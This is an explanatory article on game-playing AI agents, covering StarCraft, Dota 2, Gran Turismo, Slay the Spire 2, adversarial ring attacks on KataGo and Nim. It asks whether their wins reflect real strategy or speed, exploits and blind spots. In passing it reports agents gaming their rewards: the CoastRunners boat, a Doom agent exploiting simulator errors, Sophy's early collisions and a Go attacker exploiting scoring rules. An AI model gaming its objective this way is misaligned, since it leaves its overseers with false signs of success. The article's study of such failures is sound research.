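TLO's rating was about 6,336. In the researchers' model, a player rated $r$ beats a player rated $r'$ with probability $\Phi\big((r - r')/568\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. AlphaStar's Protoss would therefore have won about 46% of games against TLO, and its Zerg about 19%. Under the tighter limits, AlphaStar was extremely strong but rated below TLO, a professional whom the earlier version had beaten 5–0.

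Anonymity probably helped AlphaStar, since opponents couldn't study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't measure how well it would perform in repeated games against the same people. Korzekwa looked at games from the summer of 2019 that players believed they had played against AlphaStar, and saw it trap itself inside its base with buildings, crowd its army into dangerous bottlenecks, and stick to plans that weren't working. In October, a researcher quoted by Garisto (2019) called it the strongest StarCraft program to date but nowhere near a world champion.

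Contributors to a forum discussion that includes a post by franzji (2019) report that it did beat a champion soon afterwards, winning 4–1 against the leading Zerg player, Serral, at a fan convention, though he was using unfamiliar equipment without his own keyboard settings. That is a serious handicap in a game that depends so much on practised hand movements.

### Workers, Stalkers and other strange choices

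After the first matches, TLO said that AlphaStar had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of. The clearest example is that it kept building workers at a base when players would usually expand. Each extra worker adds less income than the last, so players usually build a second base before the first is full. AlphaStar expanded later. Irpan found that players had massed workers before, but not to this extent, and that the spare workers make enemy raids less damaging.

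A person can copy AlphaStar's habit of overbuilding workers without any special speed. Viewers of the later online games noticed the same habit, so it seems to have persisted under the limits. Professionals apparently didn't adopt it. At the end of 2020, one follower of the main Korean league counted 1,003 games since the demonstration and knew of none in which a player had overbuilt workers as protection against raids. Professionals may have been too conservative, but AlphaStar was also bad at dealing with raids, as its loss to MaNa showed, and a player who defends well has less use for spare workers.

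AlphaStar's other striking choice was to build huge numbers of Stalkers, early ranged Protoss units that can learn to teleport short distances. They normally lose to a tougher unit, the Immortal. In the fourth game against MaNa, AlphaStar wore down his Immortals with Stalkers that jumped in and out of range, at times attacking from three sides at once. Irpan suspected the plan might work only with superhuman control. That seems right, because MaNa's Immortals beat a Stalker army in the live game, and TLO's later comments suggest the Grandmaster version no longer had the control that had made up for the Stalkers' weakness.

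Other oddities are harder to judge. AlphaStar sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying raiders, to disrupt an opponent's economy. According to PCGamesN, it also left the entrance to its base open and repeatedly attacked up ramps, where the defender has the advantage. An agent that wins most fights can win games despite bad habits like these, so its victories are no evidence that the habits are sound.

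The best testimony that AlphaStar found new strategies under the tighter limits comes from Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, a professional player who had advised DeepMind. He said that it had the speed of the best players but strategies entirely its own, and that its play made him question how much of the game professionals had explored, though he didn't name a particular build order. MaNa also saw strategies that differed from those of human players, but he saw weaknesses in AlphaStar's play too.

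### OpenAI Five's early buybacks

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. OpenAI Five was a team of five agents that learned the game together through self-play. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. ONE Esports reports that both games took less than 40 minutes.

The teams played a reduced version of the game, with some simpler rules and a choice of 17 heroes instead of more than 100. Vinyals and colleagues note that hard-coded routines handled parts of OpenAI Five's play and that it wasn't limited to one screen.

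The small hero pool affected strategy as well as training time. With 17 heroes, there are 4,900,896 ways to pick two teams of five, few enough for a program to evaluate them all when choosing its team. In a later post, Irpan (2019) points out that this approach would fail with the full set of heroes.

OpenAI gave OpenAI Five's reaction time as 250 milliseconds, which is within human limits. The program still had an advantage over people, who can react that quickly when they are waiting for one particular event but can't stay ready for every possible event for 40 minutes. At an earlier showcase, one of the human players chose a hero called Axe and planned to teleport next to his enemies and force them to attack him. Each time he arrived, OpenAI Five immediately turned him into a harmless animal, which made the plan useless.

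The choice that drew attention in OpenAI Five's match against OG needed no reflexes. When a hero dies, the player can wait for it to return or pay gold to bring it back at once, which is called a buyback. People usually save that gold for late in the game. OpenAI Five bought heroes back early, and Player.One (2019) reports that this let it keep up the pressure on OG. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said he wasn't surprised, because the program generally favoured short-term gains.

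His explanation doesn't settle whether the buybacks were good strategy or a side effect of training. They may also have suited OpenAI Five better than they would suit people. Returning to a fight early helps more when a team's five members react faster and coordinate better than people do, and the gold matters less if the team is likely to win before the late game.

### Three days of public games

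OpenAI wanted to know whether people could find tricks that beat the program, so it let anyone play against it from 18 to 21 April 2019. The program won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. GamesBeat reported that the first human win came after 459 games.

Four teams accounted for at least 19 of the bot's 42 losses. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games and three others each won three in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning each game, the probability of winning any given three in a row would be about 1 in 5 million. The successful teams either were far better than the rest or had found a repeatable way to win.

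WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that two teams apparently worked out the best way to beat OpenAI Five. Their plan may have exploited weaknesses that observers had already noticed, since the program played worse in slow, defensive games and when it fell behind. The first team to beat it, the Thai professionals Alpha Red, needed 45 minutes, longer than either of the games OG lost to it. This is only one game, but it fits a program that relied on early pressure.

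OpenAI's earlier program for one-against-one Dota had clearer weaknesses. At a 2017 event, players tried to beat it by any means over more than 1,000 games. One successful trick, according to OpenAI, was to lure the computer-controlled soldiers away as soon as they appeared, until dozens were chasing the player around the map. The program had never encountered this and had no effective response.

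In the public games, OpenAI Five's strategy was sound enough to beat nearly everyone, including people who were looking for a trick to defeat it. A few teams learned to beat it within three days, while its strategy stayed fixed.

### Racing lines and head-on attacks

Racing measures a new idea more directly, because a better line around a corner shortens the lap time. Sony AI's agent Gran Turismo Sophy, presented in 2022, learned to drive in the racing game Gran Turismo. It beat top players' lap times and then raced against four of them. The human team won on points in July 2021, and Sophy's team won a rematch that October.

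Drivers said Sophy took racing lines they hadn't thought possible. It carried more speed into corners, whereas the usual advice is to enter slowly and leave fast. Drivers already knew most of its passing moves, such as using the low air pressure behind another car to catch up and overtake.

Speed alone would have made Sophy a bad opponent, since an agent rewarded only for progress can gain by hitting other cars. Sony's researchers therefore penalized collisions, with extra penalties for hitting a car from behind and for contact that was Sophy's fault. Penalties that were too weak left the agent aggressive, but raising them too far made it timid, and it let others pass. Gran Turismo's rules on fair driving rely partly on human stewards' judgement, so no simple reward could fully express them.

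In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight trials, a simulated air combat contest in which an agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 using guns only. The agent often flew straight at the pilot and fired as they closed. Human pilots train to avoid this attack because the aircraft may collide, but a crash in the simulation endangered no one. The simulator also gave the agent the other aircraft's exact position and movement, so it could aim in the fraction of a second available. A real aircraft would have to get that information from imperfect sensors.

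### What is left at human speed?

Developers can test how much speed matters by slowing an agent down and training it again. Vinyals and colleagues did this with AlphaStar in a simplified league. With half the final action limit, its rating was 1,536, almost the same as the 1,540 it had with the full limit. With a tenth, it fell to 1,145. Removing the limit also lowered the rating, to about 1,400. The researchers suggest that an agent with unlimited actions spends its training perfecting its control of units instead of learning varied strategies.

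This is good evidence that the Grandmaster version didn't need all the speed its limit allowed. But its opponents in the test were other programs, so we can't infer how a half-speed AlphaStar would do against professionals. Sony's researchers ran a similar test on Sophy, whose normal reaction time was about 25 milliseconds. With delays of up to 250 milliseconds, Sophy still set lap times no human had matched.

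More recent work builds in speed limits from the start. EA's hockey agent, playing at roughly human speed, still found exploits that human testers had also found, so an agent under such limits can discover tactics people can use. However, its task was simpler than AlphaStar's because it had only one goalkeeper to beat and no opponent that could learn.

The massed Stalkers, the instant replies to Axe and the head-on gun attacks all lose most of their value without superhuman control or perfect information. Extra workers, early buybacks and faster corner entries don't require either, so people can try them. The evidence is strongest for Sophy's racing lines, since a lap time doesn't depend on an opponent's mistakes. The workers and buybacks still need a fairly simple experiment that trains the same agent with and without the habit, at human speed, and compares the results against strong players.

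## What does an agent learn when its only opponent is the game's design?

In a turn-based, single-player game, an agent can't win through faster reflexes or by surprising or misleading a human opponent. This removes two of the explanations for a win that are hardest to rule out, but the agent can still win through a bug, an overpowered option or hidden information.

Slay the Spire 2 is a game of this kind, which Mega Crit released in unfinished form in March 2026. The player chooses a character with a small, weak deck of cards and climbs through three acts of fights, shops and random events. In a fight, the player draws cards each turn and spends limited energy to play them. The game shows what each enemy is about to do. After most fights, the player may add one of several cards to the deck. Objects called relics give permanent effects. An attempt, called a run, ends when the character dies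 or beats the last boss, about 50 floors up. Difficulty levels called Ascensions add handicaps, such as 25% less gold from enemies and chests, according to Untapped.gg's *Slay the Spire 2 Ascensions Guide*. At Ascension 10, the highest, the third act ends with two boss fights in a row.

Finding overpowered combinations is part of the appeal of *Slay the Spire 2*. Its developer, Mega Crit, wants players to break the game and enjoys weakening the cards responsible, according to GamesRadar+'s *Slay the Spire 2 devs want you to "break the game"*. So a deck that easily beats the bosses may be something the designers wanted players to find. But the studio also wants a win at the highest difficulty to be a "monumental achievement" for a fraction of devoted players, according to its April patch notes, reposted in OP.GG's *Beta Patch Notes* (2026). An agent that wins most of its runs at that difficulty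 either plays very well or has found something the designers would want to patch.

Patches are frequent and can change more than numerical values. Mega Crit found one boss, Doormaker, so hard to balance that it removed him and designed a replacement, according to PCGamesN's *Slay the Spire 2's creator reveals the inspiration*.

### How AlphaDefect trains

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaDefect*, describe an agent with a separate network for each of six characters. The network makes every decision in a run, both in fights and between them. It trains on the game's own code with the graphics removed, so it can't learn to exploit errors in an imitation, as the Doom agent did. Self-play is impossible without an opponent, so training works as follows:

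1. Several hundred copies of the game run at once. For most characters, half of them play full runs and save the deck, relics and health at each choice of route.
2. The other copies practise fights, mostly from these saved states, with new random draws.
3. For practice against the last two bosses, the program favours uncertain fights. If $\hat{p}$ is the estimated chance of winning, it picks a fight in proportion to $[\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})]^3$, so an even fight is about 21 times as likely to come up as one with a 90% chance of success.
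4. The training algorithm updates the network using both the full runs and the practice fights.

A card picked in the first act may decide a fight in the third, which makes it hard to assign credit. For choices outside combat, the algorithm calculates how much better choice $k$ turned out than expected:

$$\hat{A}_k = (R_k + V_{k+1} - V_k) + 0.95\,\hat{A}_{k+1}$$

Here $R_k$ is the reward earned before the next choice outside combat, and $V_k$ is the network's estimate of future reward at choice $k$. Suppose the agent takes a card, picks the next room and then makes 40 decisions in a fight. If credit faded by 5% with every decision, the card would get about 12% of the credit for a surprise at the end of the fight. If credit fades only with choices outside combat, the card gets 95%. This design seems sensible, but Chen and colleagues never finished a test of how much it helps.

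The agent earns about 7 points in a winning run, 4 of them for beating the final boss. Early in the project, it also earned points for health, relics and card upgrades. The researchers removed these rewards, partly because the point values overvalued relics and upgrades by factors of two to six. An agent trained with these rewards might have collected relics at the expense of winning, much as the CoastRunners boat collected targets.

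Some training fights also looped for thousands of decisions, so the researchers wrote rules that end a turn if the position keeps repeating and count a fight as lost after a long stretch without progress. Applying these rules to 1,000 finished runs with a character called the Silent changed only one result, so the network playing that character doesn't depend on stalling to win.

### Win rates at the highest difficulty

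Chen and colleagues tested each network on 1,000 to 3,000 runs that it hadn't seen in training. They also tested a version with search, which simulates the outcomes of likely moves during the hardest fights. They took human results from Spire Codex, a site where players upload their runs.

| Character | Training decisions | Agent without search | Agent with search | Uploaded human runs | Frequent uploaders who win at least 80% |
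|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 6.7 billion | 76.7% | 80.3% | 14.8% | 2.4% |
| Regent | 2.1 billion | 74.1% | 77.2% | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Silent | 1.3 billion | 71.3% | 74.0% | 19.9% | 5.1% |
| Ironclad | 1.4 billion | 67.9% | 73.1% | 10.9% | 1.9% |
| Necrobinder | 1.4 billion | 63.1% | 67.6% | 11.5% | 0.9% |
| Fool | 1.3 billion | 62.2% | 68.0% | 13.4% | No figure |

Frequent uploaders are players who have uploaded at least 20 runs with that character. Their figures come from a slightly earlier version of the game than the agent's results for the Ironclad and the Necrobinder.

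The results carried over to the released game. On a public livestream, the networks won 645 of 866 runs, close to the 642.5 expected from the researchers' own tests.

The agent also makes its choices using only what a player can see, although its value estimates had access to hidden information, such as the order of the cards, during training. The researchers found that one version of the search had access to the true rewards after a fight, but fixing this lowered the Fool's win rate by only 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

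### Expert level, but not beyond every expert

AlphaDefect wins roughly four to six times as often as the people who upload their runs. That is an easy standard to beat, because uploaders range from beginners to experts. Frequent uploaders are a better comparison. Of the 667 records in which one uploader played one character at least 20 times, 19 show a win rate of 80% or more. AlphaDefect reaches 80% with only one character, and only when it uses search.

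Luck affects these human records. A player who would win 70% of runs in the long term has about a 24% chance of winning at least 16 out of 20, so some of the 19 may belong to players no better than the agent. Some players may also have quit mid-fight and replayed the fight knowing which cards would come, which is possible in the original game. But Chen and colleagues also cite a report by the research group Epoch AI that top players win at least 80% of runs at the highest difficulty. The term "expert-level" in the paper's title is therefore fair, but a claim that the agent surpasses every expert would need a direct comparison. The best players and the agent could play the same few hundred seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random events, without replaying fights.

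Haobo Huang, one of the paper's co-authors, separately developed an agent for the Silent that gives a stronger reason for caution. Its larger network won 81.6% of 3,000 new runs without search, whereas AlphaDefect's Silent won 71.1% on the same version of the game. AlphaDefect's Silent therefore loses about one run in ten that a better policy would win. Huang's agent had much more training, which suggests that AlphaDefect isn't close to the best possible win rate with the other characters either.

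About a week after the game's release, players had collectively made more than 25 million runs, while the agent's 1.3 billion decisions correspond to about 1.6 million. But a single network learns from all of its games, and no player can remember a million runs.

### What the win rate depends on

Chen and colleagues took the Ironclad's partly trained network and continued training it in several ways. In one version they hid the identity of every card, relic and enemy but left the numbers, such as damage. This network won none of its 1,000 test runs, though it reached the third act in 31% of them, while an unaltered copy won 57.3%. In another version they removed the game's own calculations of what each move would do, and the win rate fell by only 8.3 points. Dropping the practice fights made no measurable difference at that stage.

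The first result shows how much the agent's skill depends on knowing particular cards and enemies. It doesn't show that the network merely memorized them, since a person who couldn't tell the cards apart would also do badly. The network had also learned to rely on card and enemy identities before the researchers removed them. A packaging error created a milder version of the test by erasing what the Regent's network had learned about individual cards and relics, and that network still won 11 of 28 livestream runs.

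A patch tests more directly whether an agent depends on an overpowered option. The Defect's network had trained on versions 0.107.1 and 0.111.0. On version 0.113.1, after the researchers added the new content to its tables, it won 76.9% of 1,000 runs, compared with 76.7% before. The Silent's win rate also barely changed. Either network is therefore unlikely to have relied on something the patch removed, though win rates would also have stayed about the same if the patch didn't affect the cards the networks played most.

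What a network learns with one character doesn't carry over to another. The Fool's network lost all 192 runs when it played as the Necrobinder without retraining.

They also took the 241 runs in which the Defect lost to one of the last two bosses and replayed the fights with new random outcomes. A fight-solving program given those outcomes in advance beat both bosses in 191 cases, or 79%. The network won 41% without search and 46% with it. So most of these decks could have won with perfect foresight, and deck-building alone doesn't explain the losses.

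The solver has information that players lack, so its 79% isn't a fair target for any player. In a separate test with the Fool, a search that could see the future won only 2.8 points more than the ordinary search. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agent is limited more by poor estimates of how good a position is than by hidden information. The solver may have gained much of its lead by searching each fight for up to two minutes, but this test can't separate the effect of longer searches from that of foresight.

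### Unusual cards and relics

If AlphaDefect had found strategies that experts missed, its choice of cards would be a good place to look. Over the cards that both were offered often enough, the networks' preferences broadly match those of players, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.76. But there are some large differences. The percentages here show how often each side takes a card when the game offers it:

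| Character | Card the agent takes more often | Agent / players | Card the agent takes less often | Agent / players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | FTL | 76% / 25% | Darkness | 1% / 28% |
| Silent | Leap | 86% / 22% | Knife Trap | 0% / 38% |
| Ironclad | Stone Armor | 85% / 19% | Dark Embrace | 1% / 41% |
| Necrobinder | Shroud | 87% / 19% | Capture Spirit | 4% / 30% |

The human figures come from players of all levels, who mostly lose at this difficulty, so experts may already agree with the agent about Stone Armor. The networks' preferences also look more extreme because a network always makes the same choice in the same position, while the human figures average many people's different tastes.

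The best-tested case is Knife Trap, one of several cards built around Shivs, which are small throwing knives. Many players build the Silent's deck around Shivs, but AlphaDefect's network almost never does. Junpei Komiyama, another co-author, trained a variant that took half of its early training data from positions in human runs, then continued training it without human data. This network uses both Shivs and poison, and it takes two typical Shiv cards about 30% of the time. It won 72.7% of runs, statistically indistinguishable from the original network's 71.3%.

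So the original network seems to have avoided Shivs out of habit rather than because it discovered they were weak. Once a network wins with poison, it gets little practice with Shivs, plays them badly and learns that they lose. AlphaZero's training runs settled on different replies to the Ruy Lopez in much the same way. The evidence on Shivs isn't conclusive, because each version was trained only once and Komiyama didn't report a separate win rate for decks built mainly around them.

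The evidence about relics is weaker. At the start of each act, a character called an Ancient offers a choice of relics. Of the roughly 100 relics that came up often, each network always chose five to eight and always passed over 25 to 32. Three of the six networks always took Big Mushroom. The Necrobinder's network always took Touch of Orobas, and the Regent's never did. Spire Codex has no comparable figures for human players, so these choices may not be unusual.

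Kaneko (2026) highlights the agent's preference for a relic whose Japanese name means "stone humidifier" in *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*, an interview with Komiyama. This preference isn't evidence that the relic is better than the alternatives. According to the headline, the agent also never gives up on a run, which is easier to accept as an advantage because people abandon bad runs that they might still have won. Players could copy this persistence without learning anything new about the cards.

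Anyone could test the relic with the code, networks and seed lists that Chen and colleagues have released. The agent would play the same 1,000 seeds twice, once as usual and once with the relic forbidden. The margin of error would probably be 2 to 4 percentage points, so the test could miss a small benefit. It would also measure only the relic's value to this network, and a person with a different style might get less from it.

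Chen and colleagues don't identify any strategy that was new to strong players. When they pushed the Defect towards standard deck types, its win rate fell by 6 to 12 points, but the network had little experience of playing those decks. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the standard decks are worse for a player who knows them.

### Amber Eye and the ChoomBattler bot

Amber Eye, an agent for the first Slay the Spire, appeared in December 2026. Its developers built it partly to find strategies that players didn't know. It won 90 of 100 runs with one character at the game's hardest setting, though its play was visibly wasteful. Because it played only 100 runs, its true win rate could be from about 83% to 94%. Even the low end would be expert level, but the result isn't comparable with AlphaDefect's because the games differ.

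The waste matters to anyone hoping to learn from Amber Eye because a high win rate, as with AlphaStar and its odd habits, doesn't show that each unusual choice is sound. Amber Eye's developers would have to test those choices separately.

In November 2026, a self-taught bot drew attention for beating people at another card game, ChoomBattler, a fan-made online version of the official Cyberpunk card game. PlayGround.ru reports that the bot learned from millions of games against copies of itself and reached first place on the ranking table with 92 wins and 5 losses. It sees only what any opponent would see. The site's developers noticed that the account played almost without a break, but instead of banning it they made it an official "final boss" that anyone can challenge. It has since won more than 15,500 games and lost 468, a win rate of about 97%. Most of those wins probably came against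 ordinary players, so the win rate is less informative than whether a few people account for many of the losses, as happened with OpenAI Five.

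## Can the agents that beat experts be beaten by simple tricks?

They can, at least in Go. In 2022, researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in more than 97% of games. This program was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, an amateur player, then studied its games and used its method to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

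### How a strong player can have a large weakness

Self-play teaches an agent about the positions that its own games reach. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a Go program always loses from a certain kind of position, which comes up in one game in 1,000. Correcting the mistake would improve its win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training does little to correct it. Both sides in a self-play game also share the mistake, so neither steers toward the position. But an opponent who knows about it and can steer the game there will win almost every time. Beating experts is weak evidence that an agent is hard to exploit, because experts mostly play ordinary positions too.

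*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) distinguishes two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An "expert" finds the best move in every position that legal play can reach. No human Go player is an expert in this sense either, so an agent's failure to be one is not serious in itself. Its seriousness depends on how easily an opponent can reach the positions that the agent plays badly.

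Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in 2020 that such weaknesses exist in simulated robots. They trained opponents against humanoid figures that had learned by self-play. One opponent, meant to block a runner, won by collapsing on the ground in an odd posture, and the runner usually fell over without any contact. But these figures were far less capable than people, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill.

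In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose KataGo to rule out that explanation. There were theoretical reasons to expect the attack to fail. Idealized forms of self-play approach an equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit, and some researchers had argued that games like Go resemble rock-paper-scissors less as the players improve.

### How researchers trained an attacker against KataGo

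The researchers froze KataGo, so it couldn't learn from its losses. The attacker could show positions to KataGo's network and see its output, but couldn't read its weights. Training worked as follows:

1. The attacker started with a random network and played whole games against KataGo.
2. When it looked ahead, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies.
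3. The training algorithm learned only from the attacker's turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
4. The attacker first faced an early version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker won by exploiting how the game was scored. A Go game ends when both players pass. KataGo had trained under rules written for computers, which count every stone still on the board, even those with no hope of survival. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed while it was behind on that count. Human players would normally agree to remove those stones and give KataGo the win, so this is closer to a scoring exploit than to a strategy. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, but it lost all 1,000 test games when the researchers allowed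 KataGo to pass only if it could no longer change the result.

They then repeated the training against the corrected KataGo, and the new attacker found a real weakness.

### The ring that KataGo can't count

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the second attacker builds a group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo takes none of its many chances to save the ring. For most of the game it typically predicts a win with more than 99% confidence, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

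KataGo's developer, David Wu, posted a plausible explanation under the name lightvector in the *Ars Technica article about go*. He thinks the network learns to judge a group by, roughly, starting at any stone and following the group in every direction, counting liberties until it reaches the ends. A ring has no ends, so the network keeps going round and counts the same liberties again. If a ring has 5 liberties and the group inside it has 8, the ring will lose a race to capture, but a network that goes round twice counts 10 and evaluates the ring as winning. Wu estimates that this method works on more than 99.9% of positions in natural games, and some rings survive anyway, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder method.

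The attack used about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman when it runs 128 simulations per move. The attacker won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. When KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The true rate could be from about 58% to 84%, but even 58% is high for an attacker that loses to amateurs.

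Timbers and colleagues had independently trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when the copy ran 800 simulations per move. The two groups attacked separate programs, so a bug in KataGo's code can't explain both results.

### An amateur without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, the Go player on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the ring attack from the attacker's game records. Playing under normal conditions on a Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked program unaffiliated with the team. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would let a human professional beat anybody. He beat KataGo and another strong program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

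The attacking program did much worse against unfamiliar opponents. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against a third program, ELF OpenGo. It was at a disadvantage because it still used KataGo's network to predict their replies. But the contrast suggests that Pelrine had learned a general idea from the games, while much of the attacker's skill was specific to KataGo.

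The ring attack is a strategy that a learned agent found and people adopted. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. Wu says, however, that people already knew strong programs misjudged some looping groups. Players learn almost nothing about good Go from the attack, because a competent human opponent would save the ring.

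### Three attempts at a defence

A human player can explain the ring attack to a novice in a few minutes. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences for Go programs, training a new attacker against each defended program.

The first defense was KataGo's own. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games began from hand-made positions containing rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the original attacker, which lost 94.1% of its games to a May 2023 network playing without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*. But training the attacker further made it effective again.

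For the second defence, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It soon won more than 95% of games against each attacker it trained on, but the next attacker learned to beat it.

The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighbouring points. This may make it hard to detect that a large group connects back to itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With a lot of search, it played at roughly the level of top professionals, but it had the same weakness. The original attacker, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games when the transformer ran 512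 simulations per move.

| Defence | Simulations per move | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023 network) | 65,536 | 27% |
| More positions added (May 2024 network) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

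The 27% figure comes from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The rows don't rank the defences fairly, since the attackers had different amounts of training. The May 2024 network, for example, probably wasn't weaker than the December one, but it faced a different attacker that aimed for larger rings.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round version, beat that version in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move. At 4,096 simulations it won only 4%, whereas the original attack had remained effective against deeper search.

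Another attacker learned a trick that doesn't involve rings. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead comes back to life. This "gift" attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations per move, though it also works less well against deeper search. KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids, so the mistake isn't due to missing data.

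### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has improved since these attacks. Its project page lists a strong new large network from April 2026, and the program has since moved to transformers. In *Transformers are here*, AI Sensei, which sells analysis that runs on KataGo, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights but doesn't mention rings. Independent tests in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* give some reason for optimism, since a network mixing transformer and conventional layers resisted the ring attack better than a conventional one. Tseng and colleagues note that it was still vulnerable, however. The newest network they attacked was from May 2024, so their results don't show how the 2026 networks would fare.

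Wu considers the problem unsolved. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But rings vary in size, number of liberties, the groups inside and outside them, and much else. There are so many combinations of these features that some will still fool the network.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, achieved the best human result against KataGo in 2026 without a trick of this kind. In July, he beat it 2–1 with two extra stones at the start, a lead that the match broadcast's win-probability models put at about 18.5 points. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that in the second game he chose a long known sequence that settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, leaving KataGo fewer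 chances to complicate the game. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

Shin therefore lost about 14 points of his head start in the second game and 7 in the third. KataGo was still the better player, but not by enough to overcome the head start. Shin noticed that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind, but this stylistic weakness hurt it far less than the ring attack would have.

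### Nim, a game with a complete solution

In Go, nobody knows the best move in most positions, so researchers can find an agent's mistakes only by beating it. In Nim, they can check an agent's moves directly. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Charles Bouton published the full solution in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win by making every column even. In symbols, a position with heaps $n_1, \dots, n_k$ is lost for the player to move exactly when

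$$n_1 \oplus n_2 \oplus \cdots \oplus n_k = 0$$

where $\oplus$ means adding in binary without carrying. Zhou and Riis start their five-heap game with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns are odd. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes them even, so that move wins.

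The winning rule in Nim is hard for a network to learn because it depends on parity, or whether a number is odd or even. Hiding a single heap can remove all information about who is winning, whereas a player who sees most of a Go board can make a reasonable guess about who is ahead. A network that has learned part of the Nim rule may therefore do no better than one that has learned nothing, which leaves no early gains for training to build on. Self-play makes this worse because early games are full of mistakes, so many winning positions end up labeled as lost.

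Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on three sizes of the game:

| Heaps | Possible positions | How often the network correctly judged who was winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50%, the same as guessing |

With seven heaps, the network's choice of moves was also close to random. The starting position has three winning moves, and the program didn't settle on any of them after more than 4 million simulations. Even the five-heap program badly misjudged some positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take 7 from the last heap. The network gave taking 8 a probability of 97.4%, and 4 million simulations didn't correct it. That is more than 1,000 simulations for every position in the game, so an exhaustive search would have found the answer with far less work.

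### Is the limit in the network or in the training?

To find the cause, Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap program's network with tables that store a separate entry for every position. The tables reached about 80% accuracy and chose the best move about twice as often as the network. The researchers conclude that the network, not self-play, was the problem. This conclusion fits the move choices, but the network judged who was winning at least as well as the tables did. Five heaps is also the size where the network did best, and a table can't help with positions the program has never visited.

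In a version where each player owns some of the heaps, the program learned to play perfectly within ten rounds of training. But the best strategy in that version is to take one counter each turn, so the whole game is easier, not just free of parity.

Zhou and Riis say they haven't proved that AlphaZero-style programs can't master Nim. Their network was fairly small and had to learn for itself that the order of the heaps doesn't matter. Riis later found that a network given only the current position does little better than guessing, but one also given the previous position can learn a workable rule, as Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* explains.

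Suppose every column was even before the opponent reduced a heap from $a$ to $b$. The imbalance is now $a \oplus b$, whatever the other heaps contain, so the network can calculate it from the opponent's move without combining all the heaps. If the opponent cuts a heap from 7 to 4, the imbalance is 3, and the player has to cancel it in some heap. This makes the agent a better champion, because it helps a player who is already winning to stay ahead. It doesn't make the agent an expert, because it doesn't find the first winning move from an arbitrary position.

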